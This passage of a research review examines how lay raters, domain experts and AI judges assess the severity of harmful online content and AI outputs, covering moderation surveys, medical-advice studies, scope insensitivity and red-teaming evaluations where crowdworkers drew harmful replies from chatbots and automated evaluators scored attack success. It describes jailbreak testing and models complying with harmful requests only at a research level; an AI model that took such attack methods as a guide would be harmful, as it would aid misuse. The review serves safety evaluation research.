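where $y$ is the severity score, $x$ is the rank counted from the bottom (1 for the least severe kind, 66 for the most), $A$ sets the starting level and $k$ sets the rate of growth. The rate ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam. In the United States it was 0.029, so each step up the ranking added about 3%. Answers to the question about upset rose in something closer to a straight line.

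The gap between child exploitation imagery and engagement abuse looks much larger on the money-based measure than on the five-point scale. US participants gave them average ratings of 4.68 and 2.48 on the five-point scale, a ratio of 1.88. The money-based scores were 258,633 and 17,453, a ratio of almost 15.

On average, US participants placed child exploitation imagery 47% of the way from their own lowest answer to their own highest, and engagement abuse 3% of the way. The second ratio therefore doesn't mean that they thought child exploitation was 15 times as bad as clickbait. Suppose one person's lowest and highest fines are $1,000 and $2,000, and another's are $1 and $1,000,000. After rescaling, both people have scores of 0 and 550,000, although one fined the worst post twice as much as the mildest and the other a million times as much. The ratio of 1.88 is just as arbitrary, because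 it would be 2.5 if the five points ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers could provide exchange rates, such as how many cases of spam are as severe as one case of child exploitation. The rescaled scores can't provide these rates, because rescaling removes the ratios between the answers.

The exponential shape is also less informative than it sounds, because any sorted list of scores rises, and how steeply it rises depends on which kinds of content it includes. The US curve also understates the extremes, predicting a score of about 190,000 for the worst content and 29,000 for the mildest. A safer conclusion is that the gaps between neighbouring ranks are larger near the top. A platform that treats the ranks as evenly spaced would therefore give the worst content too little priority.

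### Harm, blame and the meaning of money

A fine measures blame as well as harm. Most people would set a higher fine for someone who knowingly spread a dangerous falsehood than for someone who believed it, even if both posts did the same damage.

Vahed, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, tested the effect of intent on 294 social media users in the European Union. Participants saw images, some of which showed content such as violence or racist propaganda, each with a note that the person who posted it liked or disliked it. The notes were swapped for half of the participants, so every image appeared with both. Participants then chose how long to ban the person, from 0 to 30 or more days. Bans for the same images were about 1.24 times as long when the person liked the image. Part of this difference may reflect expected harm, because a post that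 celebrates violence could encourage it.

The question about removal costs partly avoids this problem, but someone might want Facebook to spend more on removing spam because there is so much of it, rather than because they think it is severe.

Money is also an erratic scale. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service in the United States about cases in which a product had injured someone. Participants largely agreed about how outrageous each company's behaviour was and how to rank the cases, but not about how many dollars the company should pay as punishment. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, report that the awards depended strongly on the size of the company as well as on the harm. (Exxon, which like any large company stood to gain from limits on such awards, paid for the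 research.)

Rescaling partly solves this problem. If one participant's fines are all ten times another's, the two get identical scores, so participants who set high fines count the same as those who set low ones. This makes the rankings more trustworthy but discards the absolute sizes that the open-ended questions were meant to capture.

### What makes one case worse than another

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months for *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* to learn why people rank some content as worse. Twelve were ordinary social media users in North America. The other 40 were experts, 31 of whom worked for a North American technology company or a consulting company in South Asia, mostly on content policy. The other nine experts included a lawyer, a law enforcement officer and mental health researchers. Participants sorted 20 cards,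 each naming a kind of content, from most to least severe and explained their choices.

They described four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to someone's reputation or relationships) and financial. A single case can involve all four, as when someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate photos unless the victim pays. Participants also described eight "dimensions" that affect severity:

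| Dimension | How it affected participants' judgments |
|---|---|
| Perspective | Harm to the target usually counted for more than harm to a viewer |
| Intent | Good intentions often excused mild harms, but less often serious ones |
| Agency | Harm was worse if the victim had no choice |
| Experience | People were stricter about harms they had lived through |
| Scale | Harm was worse with more victims, or more people attacking one victim |
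| Urgency | Harm was worse if it needed an immediate response |
| Vulnerability | Harm to children, animals or marginalised groups was worse |
| Sphere | Participants disagreed about whether public or private harm was worse |

The interviews also revealed a ninth consideration, the medium. Just over half of the participants thought that images and video were worse than text.

Only some of these factors are about severity as defined here. The type of harm, the number of victims and their vulnerability affect how bad the consequences are. Intent is mostly about blame, and the medium mostly affects a viewer's distress. Experience is a fact about the rater. One participant, a former deputy sheriff, ranked pornography as the most severe content because she associated it with violence.

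Participants sometimes gave more weight to the victims' vulnerability than to how many there were. Most considered harm to individual children worse than coordinated attacks on many adults. This ranking is morally defensible, but it doesn't measure how many people an output could hurt.

### Users compared with moderators

Ordinary users and industry experts disagreed most notably about the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders, which users ranked as less severe on average. Some participants considered it less urgent than harms people don't choose, because viewers can choose whether to act on it. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that experts may know more about its effects from their work. The study is one of the few that directly compare users' and moderation professionals' views on severity, but its evidence is weak because it included only 12 users, the researchers did not publish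 the size of the gap, and Facebook partly funded the work.

The explanation is plausible, though. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that US participants ranked depictions of eating disorders so low. They note that someone who doesn't know what anorexia does may just see a picture of a thin person. They also warn that users may underrate less obvious harms, such as sales of prescription drugs.

Larger studies comparing users with moderators measure judgments of rule-breaking, not severity. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 users of a Reddit debating forum and compared their opinions with the volunteer moderators' decisions on 1,876 comments. Most users supported the rules, and for four of the five, over 70% rated their support at least 4 out of 5. But the correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions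 ranged from only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users tried to predict the moderators' decisions, so the gap wasn't simply due to users understanding the moderators' standards and disagreeing with them.

As with the DIVE images, the choice of items probably lowered agreement, because the study included only comments that someone had already reported. Moderators are also an imperfect standard. *Venire* (2024), which presents a tool for finding cases that moderators are likely to disagree on, cites audits in which moderators disagreed with each other on up to 16% and 23% of decisions.

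The moderator's role may explain a little of the gap. Vahed and colleagues told half of their participants that they were content moderators, and this half reported about 2.3 percentage points more of the images than the other half. They did not choose longer bans, so the role seems to have made them more willing to report images without making the content seem worse.

Research from 2025 has focused on what people want from moderation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Americans were more supportive than Germans of moderating AI outputs for accuracy, safety and bias. But people can think an output is very harmful and still oppose removing it, so their support for moderation is a poor measure of how severe they consider a harm. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports that people's sensitivities include phobias and reactions to past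 trauma, and vary with their state of mind. The same person may therefore rate a post as more or less upsetting on different days.

### Community auditors of government AI

*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay people's risk ratings align with "expert-coded" severity. In the study, 110 people recruited online acted as auditors of AI systems that governments might use. Each participant read about up to three systems and rated how risky a mistake would be, from 1 to 5. This is fairly close to a question about severity, since it assumes that a mistake has happened.

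The "experts" were the researchers themselves. They gave each system a severity code from 1 to 5, based on how likely it was to harm some groups disproportionately, how vulnerable the affected people were and how serious the consequences would be. Participants' ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each one-point increase in the code. This relationship was statistically significant, but it amounts to a difference of little more than half a point between systems coded 1 and those coded 5.

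| AI system | Researchers' severity code | Participants' mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Allocating housing programmes | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring urban air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
| Optimising renewable energy | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluating educational content | 1 | 4.00 |

Participants rated the evaluation of educational content, which the researchers considered the least severe, as riskier than the allocation of housing. The paper describes 13 systems but gives average ratings for only 12. Across those 12, the correlation between the researchers' severity codes and the average ratings works out at about 0.51, or 0.75 without the educational system. Participants' ranking therefore partly matched the researchers', but their average ratings spanned only 1.2 points, while the codes spanned four. Participants were not necessarily wrong about education. They may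 have imagined poor teaching materials reaching thousands of children, and the study had no independent panel to settle the matter.

To prepare, participants watched a video about AI bias, had to pass a short quiz on it and saw a worked example featuring a fictional social worker. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this example may have drawn participants' attention to social inequality, which was one of the things the researchers coded for.

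### From kinds of content to individual posts

Lay rankings are most useful for deciding which broad kinds of familiar content to review first. A platform in any of the eight countries could reasonably use them to review child exploitation before spam. For content ranked in the middle, such as marijuana sales, it should ask people in the country concerned. For content such as eating disorder posts, it should also ask clinicians.

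Jiang and colleagues used one scenario for each kind of content, but severity varies a great deal within a kind. For example, one insult and an organised campaign of thousands both count as harassment. The rankings therefore can't show which of 50 posts about self-injury a moderator should open first.

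## Judging outputs whose danger takes technical knowledge to see

Anyone who reads a racist insult can see most of the harm in it, but in instructions for a chemical process, a wrong temperature looks much like a right one. To rate how harmful the instructions are, a lay rater must guess at facts that only a specialist or a test could settle.

Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how to open a certain model of safe. One reply contains a ten-step method and a boast that no safe can resist it. The steps sound dramatic, but the fourth is wrong, so the safe stays shut. Another reply is a single dull sentence correcting the one measurement the burglar had wrong. A lay rater might easily give the first reply a severity rating of 4 and the second a 0, although only the second helps the burglar.

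To avoid both errors, the rater would have to know whether each step is correct, whether anything essential is missing, and whether the burglar could have found the same information with a web search. These facts mainly affect the likelihood of harm when the reply gives instructions for a crime, since the burglary is equally bad whichever reply leads to it. The same facts can also affect severity when people follow advice in good faith. For example, a wrong dose might cause a stomach ache or kill someone, depending on the drug and the size of the mistake.

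Dangerous medical advice can look ordinary. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions from patients. The paper's examples of unsafe advice include recommending salty broth during an illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby. Its examples of missing information include an answer about a child's fever that omits that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A missing warning is especially hard for a lay rater to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true.

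Useless replies to alarming requests are sometimes easy to recognise. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then provided a recipe for sauce. But if the reply had listed real chemicals that do nothing when mixed, few lay raters could have recognised that it was useless.

### Agreement in an early red-teaming study

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers try to draw harmful replies from chatbots. Three reviewers then read each conversation in a sample of 1,000 and rated the attacker's success from 0 to 4, the same scale the attackers had used to rate themselves.

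Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success. The yes-or-no kappa was 0.55 among the reviewers alone. They called this poor to fair agreement, although 0.49 and 0.55 would both be "moderate" by Landis and Koch's labels.

Part of the rise probably comes from merging the scores, because Fleiss's kappa counts any two different scores as full disagreement, even a 3 and a 4. The raters may therefore have agreed fairly often that an attack had worked, while disagreeing about how well. Merging the scores loses little for a developer who only needs to know whether an attack worked, but it removes the information about which successful attacks were worst.

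These figures provide little evidence about technical harms, because raters need no technical knowledge to judge most of the common topics, such as discrimination, hate speech and bullying. The researchers also found no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. They suggest that domain experts might have thought of such attacks.

Some attacks were technical, such as requests for instructions to make bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge the replies. They had also asked the attackers how harmful and how actionable the replies were, which came close to asking whether the instructions would work. The answers showed no clear pattern, and the researchers did not report them. This is weak evidence that lay people can't judge whether instructions would work, because the questions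 may have been poorly worded. The researchers proposed bringing in specialist organisations and letting crowdworkers flag conversations that needed an expert.

### Eight evaluators and one set of replies

Four years later, researchers still often did not define harm themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on whatever the evaluating program measured. Only 13 papers used human annotators.

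To see how much this matters, the researchers gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies, 520 from each of two older Meta models. These are the results for five of the evaluators, with the human annotator's labels for comparison:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |
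| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |

Llama 2 looks easier to attack according to the HarmBench classifier, and Llama 3 looks easier according to the OpenAI tool, but the human labels show little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the annotator had called harmful, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The OpenAI tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator had not called harmful. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Such refusals can sound alarming because they mention weapons, but they give no harmful help.

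Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 on one AI judge's five-point scale cut the success rate by over two-thirds and lowered the judge's kappa with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.31. Changing the cutoff for a judge that scored from 0 to 10 made little difference to the success rate (5.6% to 6.2%), because that judge mostly gave scores near 0 or 10. The choice of cutoff should therefore matter most when raters often use the middle of the scale, as unsure lay raters might.

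### Doing what was asked and being able to cause harm

Some of the evaluators disagreed because they were measuring different things, such as whether the model did what the user requested or whether its reply could cause harm. A lay rater can often judge whether the model did what was requested by comparing the reply with the request, but judging harm may require knowing whether the reply would work.

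The human annotator in Wan and colleagues' study followed a written rule that set different standards for severe and milder requests. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply that offered steps towards the goal counted as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work. For milder requests, such as fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

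This rule is practical for people who aren't weapons experts, because they never have to check whether a weapon would work. But it builds one of the two errors into the reference standard. If an evaluator correctly recognised some weapons instructions as useless and passed them, that would count as a miss.

Applying the rule still required knowledge. The study's first author assigned all the labels, and the researchers report that this annotator could not check some claims. Someone who can program can judge whether code would run but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one reference point, not as the truth. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 measures its agreement with one researcher, who may have misjudged some of the technical replies.

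### Wrong medical answers and harmful ones

Medicine offers a better test because physicians can check many answers against established facts, though a wrong answer isn't always harmful. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested AI models on medical questions with false information added. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers rated a sample of the answers for harm and correctness separately. They put 38.2% in the worst category for harm and judged another 46.1% wrong but only low or moderate in harm.

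The panel and an automatic check agreed on whether the answer was correct in 155 of 158 reviews. A program with an answer key could therefore identify nearly all the wrong answers, but not which ones might seriously injure a patient.

Medical experts also have methods for rating harm from what an answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts rated possible medical actions on a nine-point scale, considering both the harm of doing something inappropriate, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, and the harm of omitting something necessary, such as a critical test. When scoring AI models, the researchers counted an action as severe only if every expert had rated it severe. Otherwise, they moved it down a level.

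This rule prevents one unusually strict expert from inflating the count of severe errors. But if only one of three experts knows that two drugs interact dangerously, the rule also lowers the severity rating for recommending them together.

### How lay people rate inaccurate advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people notice when medical advice is inaccurate. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into high- and low-accuracy groups.

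In one experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated several other qualities from 1 to 5:

| Source of answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness | Tendency to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

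Participants rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, but they still called most of the inaccurate answers valid. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as to follow a doctor's, and the differences were not statistically significant. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which may have made the AI answers seem more reliable.

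An answer in the low-accuracy group wasn't necessarily dangerous. It could be there because three physicians said it might be accurate and the fourth said it was accurate. The physicians also seem to have known that AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, but the ratings of six others who didn't know showed no significant difference. Some answers in the low group may therefore have been better than their label, and lay people may have been less gullible than they seem. A developer who uses experts as the reference standard should hide the source of each answer from them too.

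Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, come closer to measuring harm. They collected answers from ChatGPT and from doctors to 100 questions on a German medical website. Sixty-four patients rated how useful the answers would have been, with about 20 ratings per answer. Three specialists in the relevant field rated each answer too, and said whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

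Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 answers were each flagged by at least one specialist. The specialists rated the flagged answers as less useful than the others (3.93 compared with 4.59 out of 5), but the patients rated the two groups about the same. Some of the problems were hard for a patient to spot. Recognizing one of them required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

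Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients can't recognise potentially harmful advice, which goes further than their evidence. They asked patients whether an answer would have helped, not whether it might be harmful. Of the 16 answers flagged as potentially harmful, 15 were flagged by only one of the three specialists. The specialists who flagged an answer also rated its usefulness, so their lower usefulness ratings partly reflect the same opinion.

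*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and gave ChatGPT the best ratings for accuracy and potential harm. The lay people gave all three models similar, favourable ratings. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. But the study is very small, and it too asked only the physicians about harm.

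None of the three studies can therefore show how well lay people would rate the severity of medical harm if asked. The AI answers in these studies also contained few serious dangers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that includes the Armbruster study, reports that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers. The three studies do show that lay ratings of trust or usefulness are poor substitutes for ratings of harm.

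### More training doesn't always mean more errors found

If detecting errors depended only on training, the number of errors that raters reported should rise steadily with experience. It didn't in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians' and ChatGPT's advice about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each looked for factual errors in 70 answers from each source:

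| Evaluator | Physicians' answers with errors | ChatGPT's answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The evaluators almost always agreed that the physician's answer was better (an alpha of 0.94), but they agreed much less about whether an answer contained an error (0.49). When one answer is plainly better, people can agree on that without finding the same faults in the worse one. A developer who asks raters only which of two answers they prefer could therefore see high agreement even though the raters overlook dangerous mistakes.

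The expert reported the most errors in both sets of answers, which could mean the expert was better at detecting errors or had a stricter definition of one. With so few evaluators, individual habits may matter as much as experience. Harm ratings can also differ by experience. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations* lists chatbot answers that specialists and trainee doctors scored differently for medical harmfulness.

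### What experts and lay users look for

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Each expert compared answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs and also gave reasons.

The experts looked for advice that agreed with current evidence, suited the individual client and referred people to a professional where necessary. They also considered how an answer might affect the reader. One psychologist called it "hugely problematic" to tell someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Several experts preferred short answers, partly because too much information can confuse or worry a client. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer and missed some of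 the inaccurate or harmful advice that the experts objected to.

The researchers then asked ten lay users for each field which answers they preferred. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists only 60%. Experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

This suggests that lay users may favor detailed answers, as GPT-4 does, but they gave no reasons, so we can't tell from the study what they were looking for. We also can't tell how often they agreed with the dietitians. If each group gave one verdict on each of the 25 pairs, the two groups could have agreed on anywhere from 44% to 84% of them. Still, a developer shouldn't treat close agreement between an AI judge and lay raters as evidence that either is right, since both may miss the same problems.

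Other studies suggest that AI judges also have more trouble with danger that isn't obvious. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found them unreliable at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but more reliable with open violence. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 455 innocent-sounding questions, each with an image of a situation in which an ordinary answer could lead to harm. GPT-5.1 failed to identify the risk in 34.5% of cases, but in only 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to make the user's intent openly malicious.

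The first figure overstates how often models miss such risks in general, because the researchers had selected cases that leading models got wrong. Giving GPT-5.1 a written safety policy for each type of risk cut its failures to 7.7%, so it could often recognise the danger when told what to look for. A written policy may not help lay raters as much. Someone who doesn't know that salty broth can harm a newborn needs to be told that, not just reminded to consider the consequences.

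### Where laboratories use domain experts

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe domain experts writing the tests for biological risks, providing human scores for comparison and checking the grading. Developers involve experts based on the test's subject, so they don't rely on lay raters to notice which replies need an expert. However, everyday chatbot conversations aren't already sorted by subject.

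OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory work. Biologists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, so a model couldn't simply repeat an answer from the web. They then introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. Because they had introduced the errors themselves, they knew the correct answers. Another 12 experts answered 52 of the questions to provide a human baseline.

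Experts don't usually grade every reply. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote questions and detailed scoring rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents. An AI model graded the replies, and OpenAI compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric. This takes much less expert time than grading every reply by hand, but if the expert and the rubric both miss a danger, it will go unnoticed in every reply.

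The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that used an expert more directly. People without a scientific education planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3, and an expert scored each plan against a rubric of 14 elements that a successful plan should contain. The developers did no laboratory work to confirm the scores and acknowledge that the test leaves out practical skill and access to materials. Even an expert's reading of a plan may be a poor guide to whether it would work, since many of the people counted as successful planners in the Hong trial never used a workable plan.

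A degree in roughly the right subject is not always enough either. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta model, gives a median score of 33% for expert biologists on a difficult molecular biology test, even though they answered only questions relevant to their expertise. A developer who hires a biologist to judge a reply about viruses should check that the biologist has worked on that kind of problem.

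*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires a report to state at least the specific qualifications of any human graders. For full credit, the report must also give the number of graders and say how the developer recruited them, partly because a single grader's mistakes or biases can distort the results. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed even after training together, so one expert may not be enough.

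*TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark covering finance, medicine and law, includes an item only if three experts in the field agree on it unanimously. This makes the labels more trustworthy but excludes disputed cases, which a rater who does well on TRIDENT may still struggle with. *ExpGuard* (2026) covers risks hidden in specialist jargon in the same three fields. AI models labelled its items, and experts then checked the financial ones and agreed with the models almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.98 for replies). The developers take this as support for the medical and legal labels too, but experts did not check those.

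Cyber risks are sometimes easier to check, because researchers can run a program on an isolated computer and see whether it works. But a successful run doesn't show how much harm it would do elsewhere. The same code might crash one office printer or shut down the computers of every hospital in a region, and judging which is more likely requires knowing where the vulnerable software is used.

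## How lay raters judge very large harms

Even a rater who knows exactly what an output would do can misjudge how bad it is. For example, an expert might tell a lay rater that one reply would certainly kill ten people and another would certainly kill 10,000. If every death counts equally, the second reply is 1,000 times as severe, but the rater will probably judge the difference to be much smaller because of scope insensitivity.

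### The diminishing response to deaths

An equation from research on the senses describes the pattern:

$$\psi = k\phi^{\beta}$$

Here $\phi$ is the size of a stimulus, such as the intensity of a light, $\psi$ is how large it seems, and $k$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 1, perceived size rises in proportion to real size. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

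*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes earlier experiments on deaths in wars. The exponent relating perceived to actual losses, $\beta$, was 0.32, so a war that killed 1,000 times as many people would seem only about nine times as large. But when participants saw the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, $\beta$ was 0.99, so perceived losses were almost exactly proportional to actual losses.

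Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested whether people value lives less when more are at risk. In one experiment, 54 students considered programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 people. They compared each programme with a transport or employment programme on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugee programme. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the small camp, 14% preferred the large camp and 42% had no preference.

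In another experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane with water-purifying equipment that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Participants chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% for large ones. These figures exclude participants who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

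In a third experiment, students' answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Students stated the minimum number of lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million, and 65% set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases. Among those 65%, the median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Yet when the same students saw the number of lives saved by each of three treatments side by side and ranked them, most preferred the treatment that saved the most.

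These experiments measured how much people valued saving lives, which is not quite the same as how severe they judge a harm to be. Still, if saving 1,500 lives seems less valuable in a larger disaster, 1,500 extra deaths may add little to the perceived severity of a disaster that has already killed 100,000.

Larger replications had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that camp size explains once the other measured effects are set aside:

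| Experiment | Original effect | Effects in the replications |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the benefit of a plane for each camp | 0.55 | 0.62 and 0.24, in the same direction |
| Comparing refugee programmes with other programmes | 0.14 | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, in the opposite direction |

In the three reversals, people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. This means the size of the surrounding disaster can shift judgments in either direction, depending on how researchers ask. The reversals don't show that people responded in proportion to the number of lives saved, because that number was the same in both camps. Raters of AI outputs usually score one item at a time, which is closer to the plane experiment, the one that replicated.

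One explanation for the diminishing response, from a British Academy article, is that people compare a death toll with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill only a few people, so a toll that rises from 2 to 20 passes those of many events people remember, while one that rises from 20,000 to 200,000 passes hardly any. If this is right, sensitivity should vary between countries. A medium-sized disaster would be more shocking in a country unused to mass deaths, so crowd raters from different countries might disagree about its severity even if they agreed on the facts.

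### Whether expertise helps

There is little evidence on whether safety experts show the same pattern, but experienced government officials do. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees for the most they would spend on hypothetical programmes. The researchers varied how many people each programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it directly affected the outcome that mattered.

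The officials' sensitivity, measured as an elasticity (which works like $\beta$ in the equation above), was 0.33 for a programme's overall impact and 0.24 for the number of people reached. At 0.24, officials would pay only about three times as much for a programme that reached 100 times as many people. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity for overall impact was 0.21.

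Officials became more sensitive to a programme's impact when they saw two versions side by side, which suggests that they had found the numbers hard to use. Some of their insensitivity could still reflect reasonable preferences, such as valuing the launch of a new programme regardless of its size. In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, members of the public also estimated how much people's valuations change when a programme's impact rises tenfold. The most common answer was tenfold, far more than their own valuations changed.

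Officials did somewhat better than the public, but their judgments were still far from proportional. They were judging benefits rather than harms, and only 13% of those invited took part, so the result is weak evidence of how virologists or policy specialists would rate harms.

### When more victims seem less bad

Raters whose concern grows more slowly than the number of victims can still rank harms correctly, because 10,000 deaths seem worse to them than ten, though not by enough. Some studies suggest a more serious problem, in which harm to fewer people seems worse. The Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010) describes research on this pattern by Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell. According to ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide*, people in one of their experiments imagined working for a company that sold tainted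 food. They were less likely to report the company when it had harmed more people.

Nordgren and McDonnell also examined 133 real jury verdicts on asbestos, lead paint and toxic mould, and found that punitive damages were lower in cases with more victims. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because cases with many victims may differ in other ways, such as how badly each person was hurt or how much the company could afford to pay.

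Whether more victims seem worse can depend on the question. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, participants judged a dentist who had harmed one, three or ten people:

| Number of victims | Minimum compensation per victim | Implied total | Willingness to punish the dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,562 | 2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 981 | 2,943 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 1,444 | 14,444 | 4.15 |

*A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* reports that compensation per victim was significantly higher for a single victim than for three or ten, with a medium-sized standardised difference of 0.52. The implied total compensation still rises with the number of victims, but less than proportionally. However, participants were most willing to punish a dentist who had harmed only one person. A developer who asked raters how much punishment an output's author deserved could therefore get a different ranking from one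 who asked about the total damage.

A single identified victim can also outweigh large numbers of deaths in people's judgments. In an experiment in *Compassion Fade*, about half of participants chose the one of two options that offered a chance of no deaths and a risk of 150. When the researchers added one identified victim to that option, only 34% chose it, although the expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. The identified victim may not fully explain the drop, since the change also removed the chance that nobody would die, which had attracted many participants.

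### How bad people consider human extinction

People's judgments of the largest possible harm also depend on which consequences they think about. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had devised a similar comparison.

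Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction "uniquely bad", because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's future.

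The researchers assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to different versions of the question. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile. The researchers expected both changes to draw attention away from immediate human deaths. In a third version, they reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, but none if everyone died. The last version described that future as far better than the present, with no war, crime or depression.

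| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human deaths, no reminder | 23% | 19% |
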